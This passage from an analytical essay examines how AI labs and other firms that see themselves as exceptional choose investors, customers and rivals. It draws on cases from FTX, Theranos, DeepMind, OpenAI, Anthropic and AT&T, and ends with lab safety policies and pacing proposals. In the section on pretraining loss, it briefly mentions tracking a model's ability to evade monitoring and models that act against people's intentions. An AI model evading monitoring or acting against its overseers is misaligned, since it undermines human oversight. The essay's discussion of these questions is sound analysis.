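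Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised to give most of his money away, took this further than almost anyone. In a March 2022 podcast interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth's value by creating a second Earth elsewhere, and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the two worlds were separate. When Cowen objected that repeated play would surely end in ruin, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

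Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.22 times the starting amount, but the chance of having anything left is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. All of the expected value comes from that chance of having 1,024 times the starting amount.

People with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of wealth is equally valuable, would never play this game, because losing everything is infinitely bad for them. If they could choose their stake, they would follow the Kelly criterion described earlier and bet 2% of their money each time. Bankman-Fried had rejected this rule on Twitter in 2020. He said he would stake about $50,000 out of $100,000 on a hypothetical bet for which the Kelly stake was about $10,000, because his utility was closer to linear.

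The argument for risk neutrality is roughly right for a small donor to a large cause. It is weaker for a billionaire who funds much of a small field, because the best projects get money first and later grants do less good. It is weakest when the whole world is at stake, because no other donors could carry on after a loss and most of the people at risk have not agreed to the bet.

The "better us than them" argument compares two probabilities of the same disaster. Even a very cautious person would prefer the lower one, so the argument does not depend on risk neutrality. Risk neutrality matters when a lab accepts a higher chance of disaster in exchange for larger or earlier benefits, such as faster medical progress. A lab that was both confident of its advantage and neutral about risk would have very little reason to slow down.

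### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw about $8 billion that it did not have. Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, had been using customers' deposits. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

The collapse does not refute the argument for risk neutrality, because anyone who keeps betting everything should expect to be ruined eventually. It was also an unfair test of the argument, which is about how much to bet and does not justify betting other people's deposits after telling them the money is safe. Many people have committed similar frauds without holding any theory of altruism.

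Some evidence connects Bankman-Fried's philosophy to the fraud. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing did not fit into his utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good. She also said he would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world if winning made it more than twice as good. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to blame him, but her second statement closely matches what he had told Cowen in public.

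If her account is accurate, he had given up two ordinary restraints, the fear of ruin and the rule against taking what belongs to others. His lack of fear alone should have worried FTX's customers, because an exchange protects them by keeping their money where they can withdraw it, and a founder who is indifferent to ruin has much less reason to do that.

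## How the self-image shapes the choice of partners, investors and customers

In 2022, months before FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which gave them nonvoting shares. A firm that is sure of its mission often has to decide whose money to take, and its conviction gives it reasons both to refuse and to accept. If its leaders think their work is unusually good, they are inclined to refuse disreputable investors and customers, whose involvement would seem to taint it. If they think the work is unusually important, almost any investor looks acceptable, because they believe a dollar does more good with them than anywhere else.

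Many firms compromise by taking the money but negotiating terms that keep the partner away from the decisions they care about most. As with a stated purpose, outsiders learn how much a firm values these terms only when keeping them is expensive. Turning down a partner the firm didn't need also reveals little, because the firm may have done it just to look principled.

### Theranos and Walgreens

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The company said this would revolutionize health care. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, charged Theranos, Holmes and its former president, Ramesh Balwani, with fraud, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's finances, what its analyzers could do, and its dealings with the military and the drug regulator (SEC, 2018).

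Theranos was short of money when it sought partners. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018) summary of the SEC's complaint, it nearly ran out in 2009, when its analyzer could process only one sample at a time and perform a single test. A more versatile version was not ready by 2010, but Holmes and Balwani began seeking contracts with national pharmacy and grocery chains. One of these chains, which the SEC called "Pharmacy A", was apparently Walgreens.

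Walgreens could have found out whether the analyzer worked by comparing its results with an ordinary laboratory's. Theranos gave prospective buyers demonstrations and tours instead. The Trusted Professional's *SEC Charges Theranos CEO, President with "Massive Fraud"* reports that Theranos ran some demonstrations on modified machines from other manufacturers without telling the people watching. The company also had employees put research equipment in the same room as its clinical laboratory, then led pharmacy executives through without explaining the difference.

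Secrecy also helped Theranos win partners. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Theranos would not let a consultant working for Walgreens see its laboratory or compare its results with a hospital's. The consultant grew suspicious, but Walgreens executives were afraid that their competitor CVS would sign with Theranos if they did not. A startup with a real invention would also guard its secrets, so the executives could take the lack of data as a sign that Theranos had one.

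Walgreens began offering Theranos's blood tests in its stores in 2013. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Theranos's analyzer could complete only a small number of tests, and the company ran most patients' samples on other companies' machines. Courthouse News reported that Holmes also told investors the military was using the technology in Afghanistan, when it had only appeared in a burn study. Theranos claimed revenue of $100 million for 2014, about a thousand times the true figure, according to the Advisory Board's *Theranos and Elizabeth Holmes charged with 'massive fraud'* (2018).

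Walgreens ended its partnership with Theranos in 2016 and sued for the $140 million it had put in. The companies later settled. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, settled the SEC's charges and gave up voting control of the company. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

A shortage of money is enough to explain why Theranos offered Walgreens an unfinished machine. The company's grand mission probably had less influence on that decision than on the people who should have asked for proof, whom it made less likely to ask. Fear of missing out on a profitable new service would have had much the same effect on Walgreens, though. The complaint is better evidence of what Holmes told people than of what she believed about her company, and she may have been sincere about the goal while lying about the machine.

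### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind's founders also needed money, but they tried to attach conditions to it. They sold the company to Google in 2014 to get funds and computing power for research without having to keep raising money from investors. Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy that the terms also barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from *The Economist*, that another agreement would put any AGI that DeepMind built under the ethics board's control.

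These conditions gave DeepMind little lasting control. Google never published the names of the board's members. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Musk hosted a meeting of the board in 2015 and came away thinking it worthless, though he was about to co-found a competitor. The text of the military condition is not public, so outsiders cannot easily judge it. In 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, which suggests that many of them thought the military condition was not working. Google dropped its weapons promise in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

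DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google called off the talks in April 2021. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019, so giving up control made little financial sense. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

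DeepMind's leaders kept asking Google for more independence because they believed AI was too important for one company to control. They failed because they had already sold the company to Google and depended on it for money and computers, so they had little to bargain with except a threat to resign.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI remained a separate company, so it had more bargaining power. It wanted money and computing power, and in July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. In return, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling its technology. OpenAI said then that licensing technology to Microsoft would let it avoid building its own product, which would have changed its focus, but three years later it released ChatGPT.

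The term that protected the mission became known as the AGI clause. Microsoft's license covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when AGI had been achieved. The clause made OpenAI's self-image part of the contract, since it reflected the beliefs that AGI would be too important to hand to an investor and that OpenAI's own board was fit to say when it existed. It also had commercial value, because a declaration of AGI would have cut off Microsoft's access to later models.

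*The Information* reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. Profit is an odd measure for the AGI clause in their agreement, which was meant to protect humanity. By then Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and had offered jobs to OpenAI's staff during the board crisis of November 2023. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%. The companies rewrote the clause at that time and revised their agreement again in April 2026.

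| Term | 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI's non-profit board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | The deal no longer depends on it |
| Microsoft's rights to AGI | None | Use of models and products until 2032 | Unchanged |
| OpenAI's payments from revenue | Not public | Until the panel confirms AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |
| OpenAI's cloud providers | Microsoft only | Others too, with some sales reserved for Microsoft | Any |

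On February 27, the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged (Willison, 2026). The last change came two months later, when they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reached the same conclusion.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had found another large supplier. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI would buy two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue. The April terms left OpenAI free to sell through any cloud provider and made Microsoft's license non-exclusive. By the end of July, Amazon had invested the full amount and owned roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to the *Financial Times* report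 cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

OpenAI gave up the AGI clause in a deal that gained it commercial freedom, and Microsoft may now use OpenAI's models until 2032, however powerful they become. But the clause had already stopped providing most of its protection in October 2025, and it was never a very good safeguard. It let OpenAI decide when AGI had been reached, though OpenAI stood to save money by declaring it early, and Microsoft had an equally strong reason to deny it.

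### Anthropic's investors and customers

Anthropic relies on the same kind of investor. Amazon invested $8 billion in it in 2023 and 2024, and Google had put in more than $3 billion by early 2025. Anthropic gave both companies minority stakes and made Amazon its main provider of cloud computing and training, but it kept them out of its governance to protect its mission. *The New York Times* reported in March 2025, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes, board seats or right to observe board meetings. Britain's competition authority had concluded a few months earlier that Google had not gained material influence over the company.

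These terms seem to have held, but they protect Anthropic only from its investors' votes. A chip supplier can still pressure a lab by delivering late, and the lab would find it hard to get chips elsewhere.

Whether to take money from the Persian Gulf was a harder choice for Anthropic. When the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, CNBC reported. But a fund with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi bought a large block. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a memo in which Amodei told employees that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment after all. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and thought that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money. He admitted the decision would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success"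 was a difficult principle to run a business on.

Amodei wanted the investors to have a purely financial stake. He worried that they could still gain influence through the promise of more money later, which no shareholder agreement can prevent. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead the next one in February 2026. Nobody has shown that either has influenced Anthropic's decisions, but outsiders would have trouble detecting this kind of influence.

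Anthropic became stricter about customers at about the same time. In September 2025 it stopped selling to companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operated, arguing that Chinese law could force them to share data with the state. Amodei later said that cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. The loss was substantial, but probably less than a tenth of Anthropic's sales, which were running at more than $5 billion a year. The restriction also protected Anthropic's business, because Chinese competitors can use Claude's answers to train their own models.

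### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that in fall 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic already permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it agreed to drop most of its remaining limits. It kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that giving those up "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

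On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with other agencies or with anyone affiliated with his department. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth called the company's conduct "a master class in arrogance and betrayal" and accused it of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

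Despite the insults, the government had a reasonable argument. A commander can't rely on a supplier that may object to a lawful mission, and in a democracy elected officials normally decide which weapons and surveillance are acceptable. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation.

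Anthropic replied that it had set its limits because it knew how Claude fails, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use of Claude in that operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have held a veto.

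Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On August 27 Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for public criticism, and that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. She also found the government's fears hard to reconcile with its conduct. The day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

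On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, even with good intentions, and that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. He thought the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

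Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree. The designation under the 2018 law stands for now. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. Anthropic has kept the two limits it applied to the Pentagon but is losing the Pentagon as a customer.

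When Hegseth called Anthropic arrogant, he was in effect accusing it of claiming an exemption from democratic control. The accusation is mostly wrong, since any supplier may decline to sell on terms it dislikes, but it has some merit. One of Amodei's reasons for the surveillance ban was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so on that point he trusted the company's judgment over the rules lawmakers had left in place. Such a judgment works more like public policy when fewer companies can supply a comparable model.

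### Self-image or computing power

The need for computing power explains most of these deals better than self-image does. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic describe themselves differently and have different legal structures, yet all turned to one or more of the same three cloud companies. The two explanations overlap, since a lab needs so much computing power partly because its leaders think it has to be at the frontier. Amodei makes this connection openly in his memo on Gulf money. But an ordinary company that wanted to lead a profitable market would need the same chips, so taking the money fits either explanation.

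Anthropic's refusal on February 26 is the best evidence that it wasn't choosing partners only for computing power, since a lab that cared only about that would have signed. The Pentagon agreement was small for a company with annualized sales of about $14 billion, but the threat attached to it was much larger. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power and hold Pentagon contracts, so a literal ban on dealing with anyone affiliated with the department could have cut off its chips. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban.

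Anthropic's leaders may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out the threat, or that the courts would let him. They may also have feared that employees would leave if they gave in. Still, they took a serious risk. The company later gave the appeals court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's purpose constrained it, in the sense Steller and Schwitteck describe, at least this once. It is weaker evidence that the company thought itself uniquely fit. By the "better us than them" argument, a lab that believed only it could be trusted with military AI should have accepted almost any terms to keep a less careful lab from taking its place. Amodei instead offered to help with the handover.

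## How firms that think themselves exceptional treat rivals

Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers would also have helped a competitor. Psychologists have found, in sports and in experiments, that people are often less generous to an opponent they particularly want to beat.

### Rivals and ordinary competitors

*Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016) defines rivalry as a relationship in which competing against a particular opponent matters more to someone than the prize can explain. One side can feel it without the other. It tends to develop between competitors who are similar, meet often and finish close together. Anthropic and OpenAI meet all three conditions, since some of their leaders used to work together, they sell similar products, and they keep overtaking each other. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom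 might not have come so quickly without their rivalry.

Kilduff and colleagues first looked at 2,788 matches in Italy's top soccer league between 2002 and 2009, and counted two teams as rivals if they came from the same city. Referees gave 42% more yellow cards in matches between rivals, an average of 6.03 compared with 4.25 in other matches. Red cards, for worse offenses, averaged 0.50 in matches between rivals and 0.33 in others. When position, time on the field and earlier cards were held equal, a player's odds of a yellow card were 73% higher against a rival, and the odds of a red card were about twice as high.

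Referees may just be stricter in such matches, so the researchers also ran experiments. In one, 70 Ohio State University students thought they were making decisions with a student from either Michigan, Ohio State's old rival, or one of two similarly ranked universities. Across the experiments, people deceived rivals more and were more willing to use unethical tactics when negotiating with them. Rivalry seemed to tie people's self-worth and status to the result, so they cared more about winning and less about how they won.

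Rivalry also affects risk-taking. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) studied every regular-season game in American professional football from 2002 to 2010. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one point, which worked 98.6% of the time, or try a harder play for two points, which worked 45.7% of the time. The kick was therefore worth 0.99 points on average and the harder play 0.91. On fourth down, a team can kick the ball away or gamble on keeping it.

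| Risky choice | Against other teams | Against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Trying for two points | 4.86% | 6.67% |
| Gambling on fourth down | 12.10% | 12.96% |

The first difference is fairly large and the second is small. Both were significant only after To and colleagues adjusted for how much risk each team usually takes and for changes between years. The gambles did the teams little harm on average, so the study shows that people accept more uncertainty against a rival, not that they decide badly. A laboratory experiment with face-to-face competition had a similar result and linked the extra risk to physical arousal and a stronger focus on gains than on losses.

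The finding about self-worth suggests why rivalry could be worse among people who believe they are exceptional, though none of these players or students had to believe that. If employees are proud of working at the most responsible lab, a competitor's success or good conduct threatens their self-worth as well as the lab's sales. Rivalry also has benefits. In *The Upsides and Dark Sides of Rivalry*, a strategy+business interview, Kilduff says that runners ran about five seconds per kilometer faster against a rival, and that having a fierce rival may make an organization's members more loyal to each other. That loyalty could also make it harder for a member to speak well of the rival.

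### AT&T and other makers' equipment

A firm with enough power can exclude its rivals instead of outperforming them. For much of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, ran most of the telephone network in the United States. The Bell System had faced strong competition after Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies had about as many telephones as it did. Many towns had two telephone companies whose customers could not call each other, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone had to pay both.

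Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted to end this duplication. His slogan was "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". According to the historian Milton Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997), Vail meant a single network that connected all telephone users, and the idea of an affordable telephone in every home came much later. Vail was right that a telephone becomes more useful with each telephone it can reach, but this benefit did not require AT&T to control the whole system, because competing companies could have connected their networks. Vail did agree that the government should regulate a telephone monopoly.

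AT&T applied the same principle to the equipment in customers' homes and offices. Its terms of service forbade customers to attach anything the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T argued that a faulty device could damage the network, and that the network would work well only if one organization was responsible for all of it. AT&T owned Western Electric, which made most of the equipment, so the ban also protected its sales.

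AT&T enforced the ban even against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear a call. Its maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1948, and in 1955 the FCC sided with AT&T because the cup made voices less clear at the other end. A federal appeals court overruled the FCC in 1956. The judges noted that callers could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that customers may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

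The Carterfone was a harder case because it carried calls between the network and another system. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, designed it for people who worked out of reach of a telephone and used two-way radios. An operator put a telephone handset into a cradle, and the device passed sound between the handset and the radio. Carter sold about 3,500 of them. In 1968 the FCC found that the device did not harm the network and struck down the ban, but it let telephone companies propose rules against harmful equipment.

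AT&T then required customers to connect other makers' equipment through a protective device rented from the telephone company. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed that badly made equipment was a real danger. It could put a dangerous voltage on a line that a repair worker might touch, send signals strong enough to leak into other people's calls, or confuse the machinery that routed and billed calls. But the panel thought that technical standards and enforced certification could prevent these harms just as well as the protective devices. The FCC adopted a registration program in 1975, and the courts upheld it in 1977. Manufacturers could now register equipment by showing that it stayed within published limits, and customers could plug it straight into the network.

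AT&T's safety argument was partly sound. A faulty telephone can harm people who did not choose it, so regulators could not leave the matter to customers. Faults are also harder to trace when many companies supply the parts. But AT&T was wrong to conclude that the network needed a single supplier, because a safe voltage is the same whoever makes the telephone. The ban relied on AT&T's ownership instead of testing, so it excluded even a harmless cup.

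AI labs also restrict what competitors can do with their products. OpenAI's terms of use have forbidden customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic has restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), the company said it feared helping developers without comparable safeguards build powerful systems. That fear is reasonable, and nobody can yet define a safe AI model precisely. But the restriction also slows competitors. If safeguards are Anthropic's main concern, it should be willing to lift the restriction for any competitor that can show it has comparable ones.

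### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

A lab can also point to its rivals' faults to justify its own speed. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led a team that built research infrastructure. He left about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter, on December 1, 2026 (Zarkesh, 2026). He believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he left partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

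He argues that Anthropic pushes the AI frontier largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead. If its rivals proved trustworthy, much of that justification would disappear. This gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of them, especially Altman and OpenAI, and to discount evidence that they have become more careful. That makes it harder to agree with them on pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up.

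The same pressure affects individual employees. People who see themselves as altruists find it painful to think that their work may do harm, and Zarkesh found that thought harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns. Good news about a rival is unwelcome to someone who has spent years racing it, and it is easier to ignore when colleagues ignore it too, which is similar to the situation in Bénabou's model of denial. Ordinary bias could lead a lab to overrate its safety advantage, and the pain Zarkesh describes would help that error last.

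Zarkesh gives several examples of Anthropic putting its position first. The company was once unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to regard progress toward AI that improves itself as desirable. It also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Zarkesh thinks the company has sped up the race by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google and by giving Chinese developers strong models to copy.

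He also gives Anthropic a lot of credit. It has published useful alignment research, worked with politicians on regulation, and set precedents for transparency. More recently, it brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next large training run, and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. These recent decisions count against a simple version of his argument, because a company that always prioritized staying ahead would not have delayed a training run.

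A lab that has a motive to distrust its rivals can still be right about them. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and had their own reasons for leaving, and a rival that says it worries about safety may not act on that worry. OpenAI had the same motive to think badly of Google's safety work, because its founders justified their lab partly by distrust of Google.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

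Zarkesh's main example of a rival's good faith came on November 22, nine days before he published the letter, when OpenAI's chief scientist released figures for pretraining loss. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that labs use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits that they would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this.

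OpenAI's loss figures covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Labs usually guard such information closely, and Zarkesh called its release "a true olive branch", since OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same. He admitted that OpenAI might favor a limit based on loss because such a limit suited its competitive position. A chart of accelerating progress may also impress investors.

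In his November essay on pacing, Amodei gave the disclosure one sentence, welcoming it as a step toward a measure of capability. Zarkesh found this dismissive, but a short, favorable mention of something only days old is weak evidence of a grudge. Anthropic's response after it had time to consider the proposal is more informative.

It responded on December 4, three days after the letter. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve, called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution", and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, then gave three objections to using loss as a limit:

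- Loss misses whatever a model learns in the second stage of training, called reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower score too, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
- A lab could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without making the model any weaker.
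- Labs might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

Kaplan suggested that labs also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Zarkesh had predicted "perfectly reasonable arguments" against almost any mechanism, and that even Anthropic might find it hard to separate them from its competitive interests. Kaplan's objections can be read as an example, but people without Anthropic's interests raised some of them too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a limit on loss would be good but worse than other proposals, partly because labs could game it, for instance by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary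 text badly. Pachocki himself had listed progress outside pretraining as a problem.

Anthropic's decision to publish its own curve is better evidence, and it counts against the strongest version of Zarkesh's argument. A company that could not take a rival's safety proposal seriously would probably not have answered it with confidential data. But Anthropic was under public pressure to do so. On November 30, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had called on Anthropic to release its figures or explain why the measure was poor, and Kaplan in effect did both. The harder test will be whether Anthropic accepts a limit that restricts it more than it restricts OpenAI, and whether OpenAI accepts one of Anthropic's measures on the same terms.

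### What one insider can establish

Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Business Insider. Without a reply from the company, outsiders have to judge Zarkesh's claims about its culture by what he was in a position to know.

His account of his own reasoning seems reliable. He says that he did not see how biased it was until he left, and he now describes his earlier attitude toward Altman as "far too cynical". Anyone can check the policy changes he lists. His account of why Anthropic made them is less reliable, since he led an infrastructure team and does not report conversations in which executives explained their decisions. He probably can't say how many colleagues share the distrust.

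People who leave a company have a reason to believe that leaving was right, just as those who stay have a reason to believe in their work. Zarkesh became surer of his view after hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, AI safety researchers and journalists. Those conversations gave him information that Anthropic's staff may lack, but employees of other labs also want people to think well of their employers.

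In September, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The resignation shows that Zarkesh was not alone in having serious doubts, but it does not confirm his claim about rivals. Better evidence would come from comparing how a lab's staff judge the same safety measure when they think a rival adopted it and when they think their own lab did. Running that experiment at several labs would show whether Anthropic is unusual.

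### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Distrust of rivals matters more when a lab's safety policy includes commitments about them. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building AGI. The promise was meant to prevent a late race that left no time for precautions. The Charter describes a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

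Later policies allow a lab to relax its requirements in response to rivals. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model do little good if people can get the same dangerous help from another.

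Anthropic had made a similar exception earlier, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In the 2024 version, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. If it did, it would admit the risk and press the government to act. Google DeepMind likewise said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

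In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally from version 3 of its policy. It wrote that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also said that one company could not meet some of the strictest security requirements without government help. Kaplan told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and promised regular public risk reports. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, according to Faisal.

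| Policy | What the lab has to conclude about others | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A rival is careful, shares its values and is close to AGI | Stops competing and helps |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival is dangerous and poorly protected | May lower its safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Others lack similar protections | May not adopt some protections |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its safeguards |
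| Anthropic, February 2026 | Others are behind, and the risk is significant | Delays development |

Only the Charter's promise depends on a lab thinking well of a rival's character. A lab that thinks poorly of its rivals would almost never have to keep that promise, but could easily invoke the exceptions that let it relax its safeguards. The labs also make these judgments themselves. OpenAI's 2025 clause is somewhat harder to abuse than an exception a lab could invoke privately, because OpenAI has to announce any change and share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

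These exceptions are a problem even when labs judge each other correctly. Suppose two labs sell models that could help someone make a weapon, and one removes its safeguards. The other can truthfully say that removing its own would add little risk, since people can already get the help elsewhere. Once both have removed their safeguards, neither can reduce the risk much by restoring its own. Each decision looks harmless by itself, but together they leave the public unprotected. The labs can restore that protection only by acting together or by following a law that binds both, and antitrust law may limit what competitors can agree between themselves.

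If Anthropic had come to believe that it would not pause alone, removing the commitment was more honest than keeping it and breaking it later. But the change also gave people less to hold the company to. Under the old policy, outsiders could ask whether Anthropic's safeguards met its own standard. Now they also have to ask whether its leaders think it is ahead, and those leaders have a reason to say it isn't.

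### The open-weights letter

Anthropic sometimes takes a different position from the other labs even when no safety policy is at stake. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

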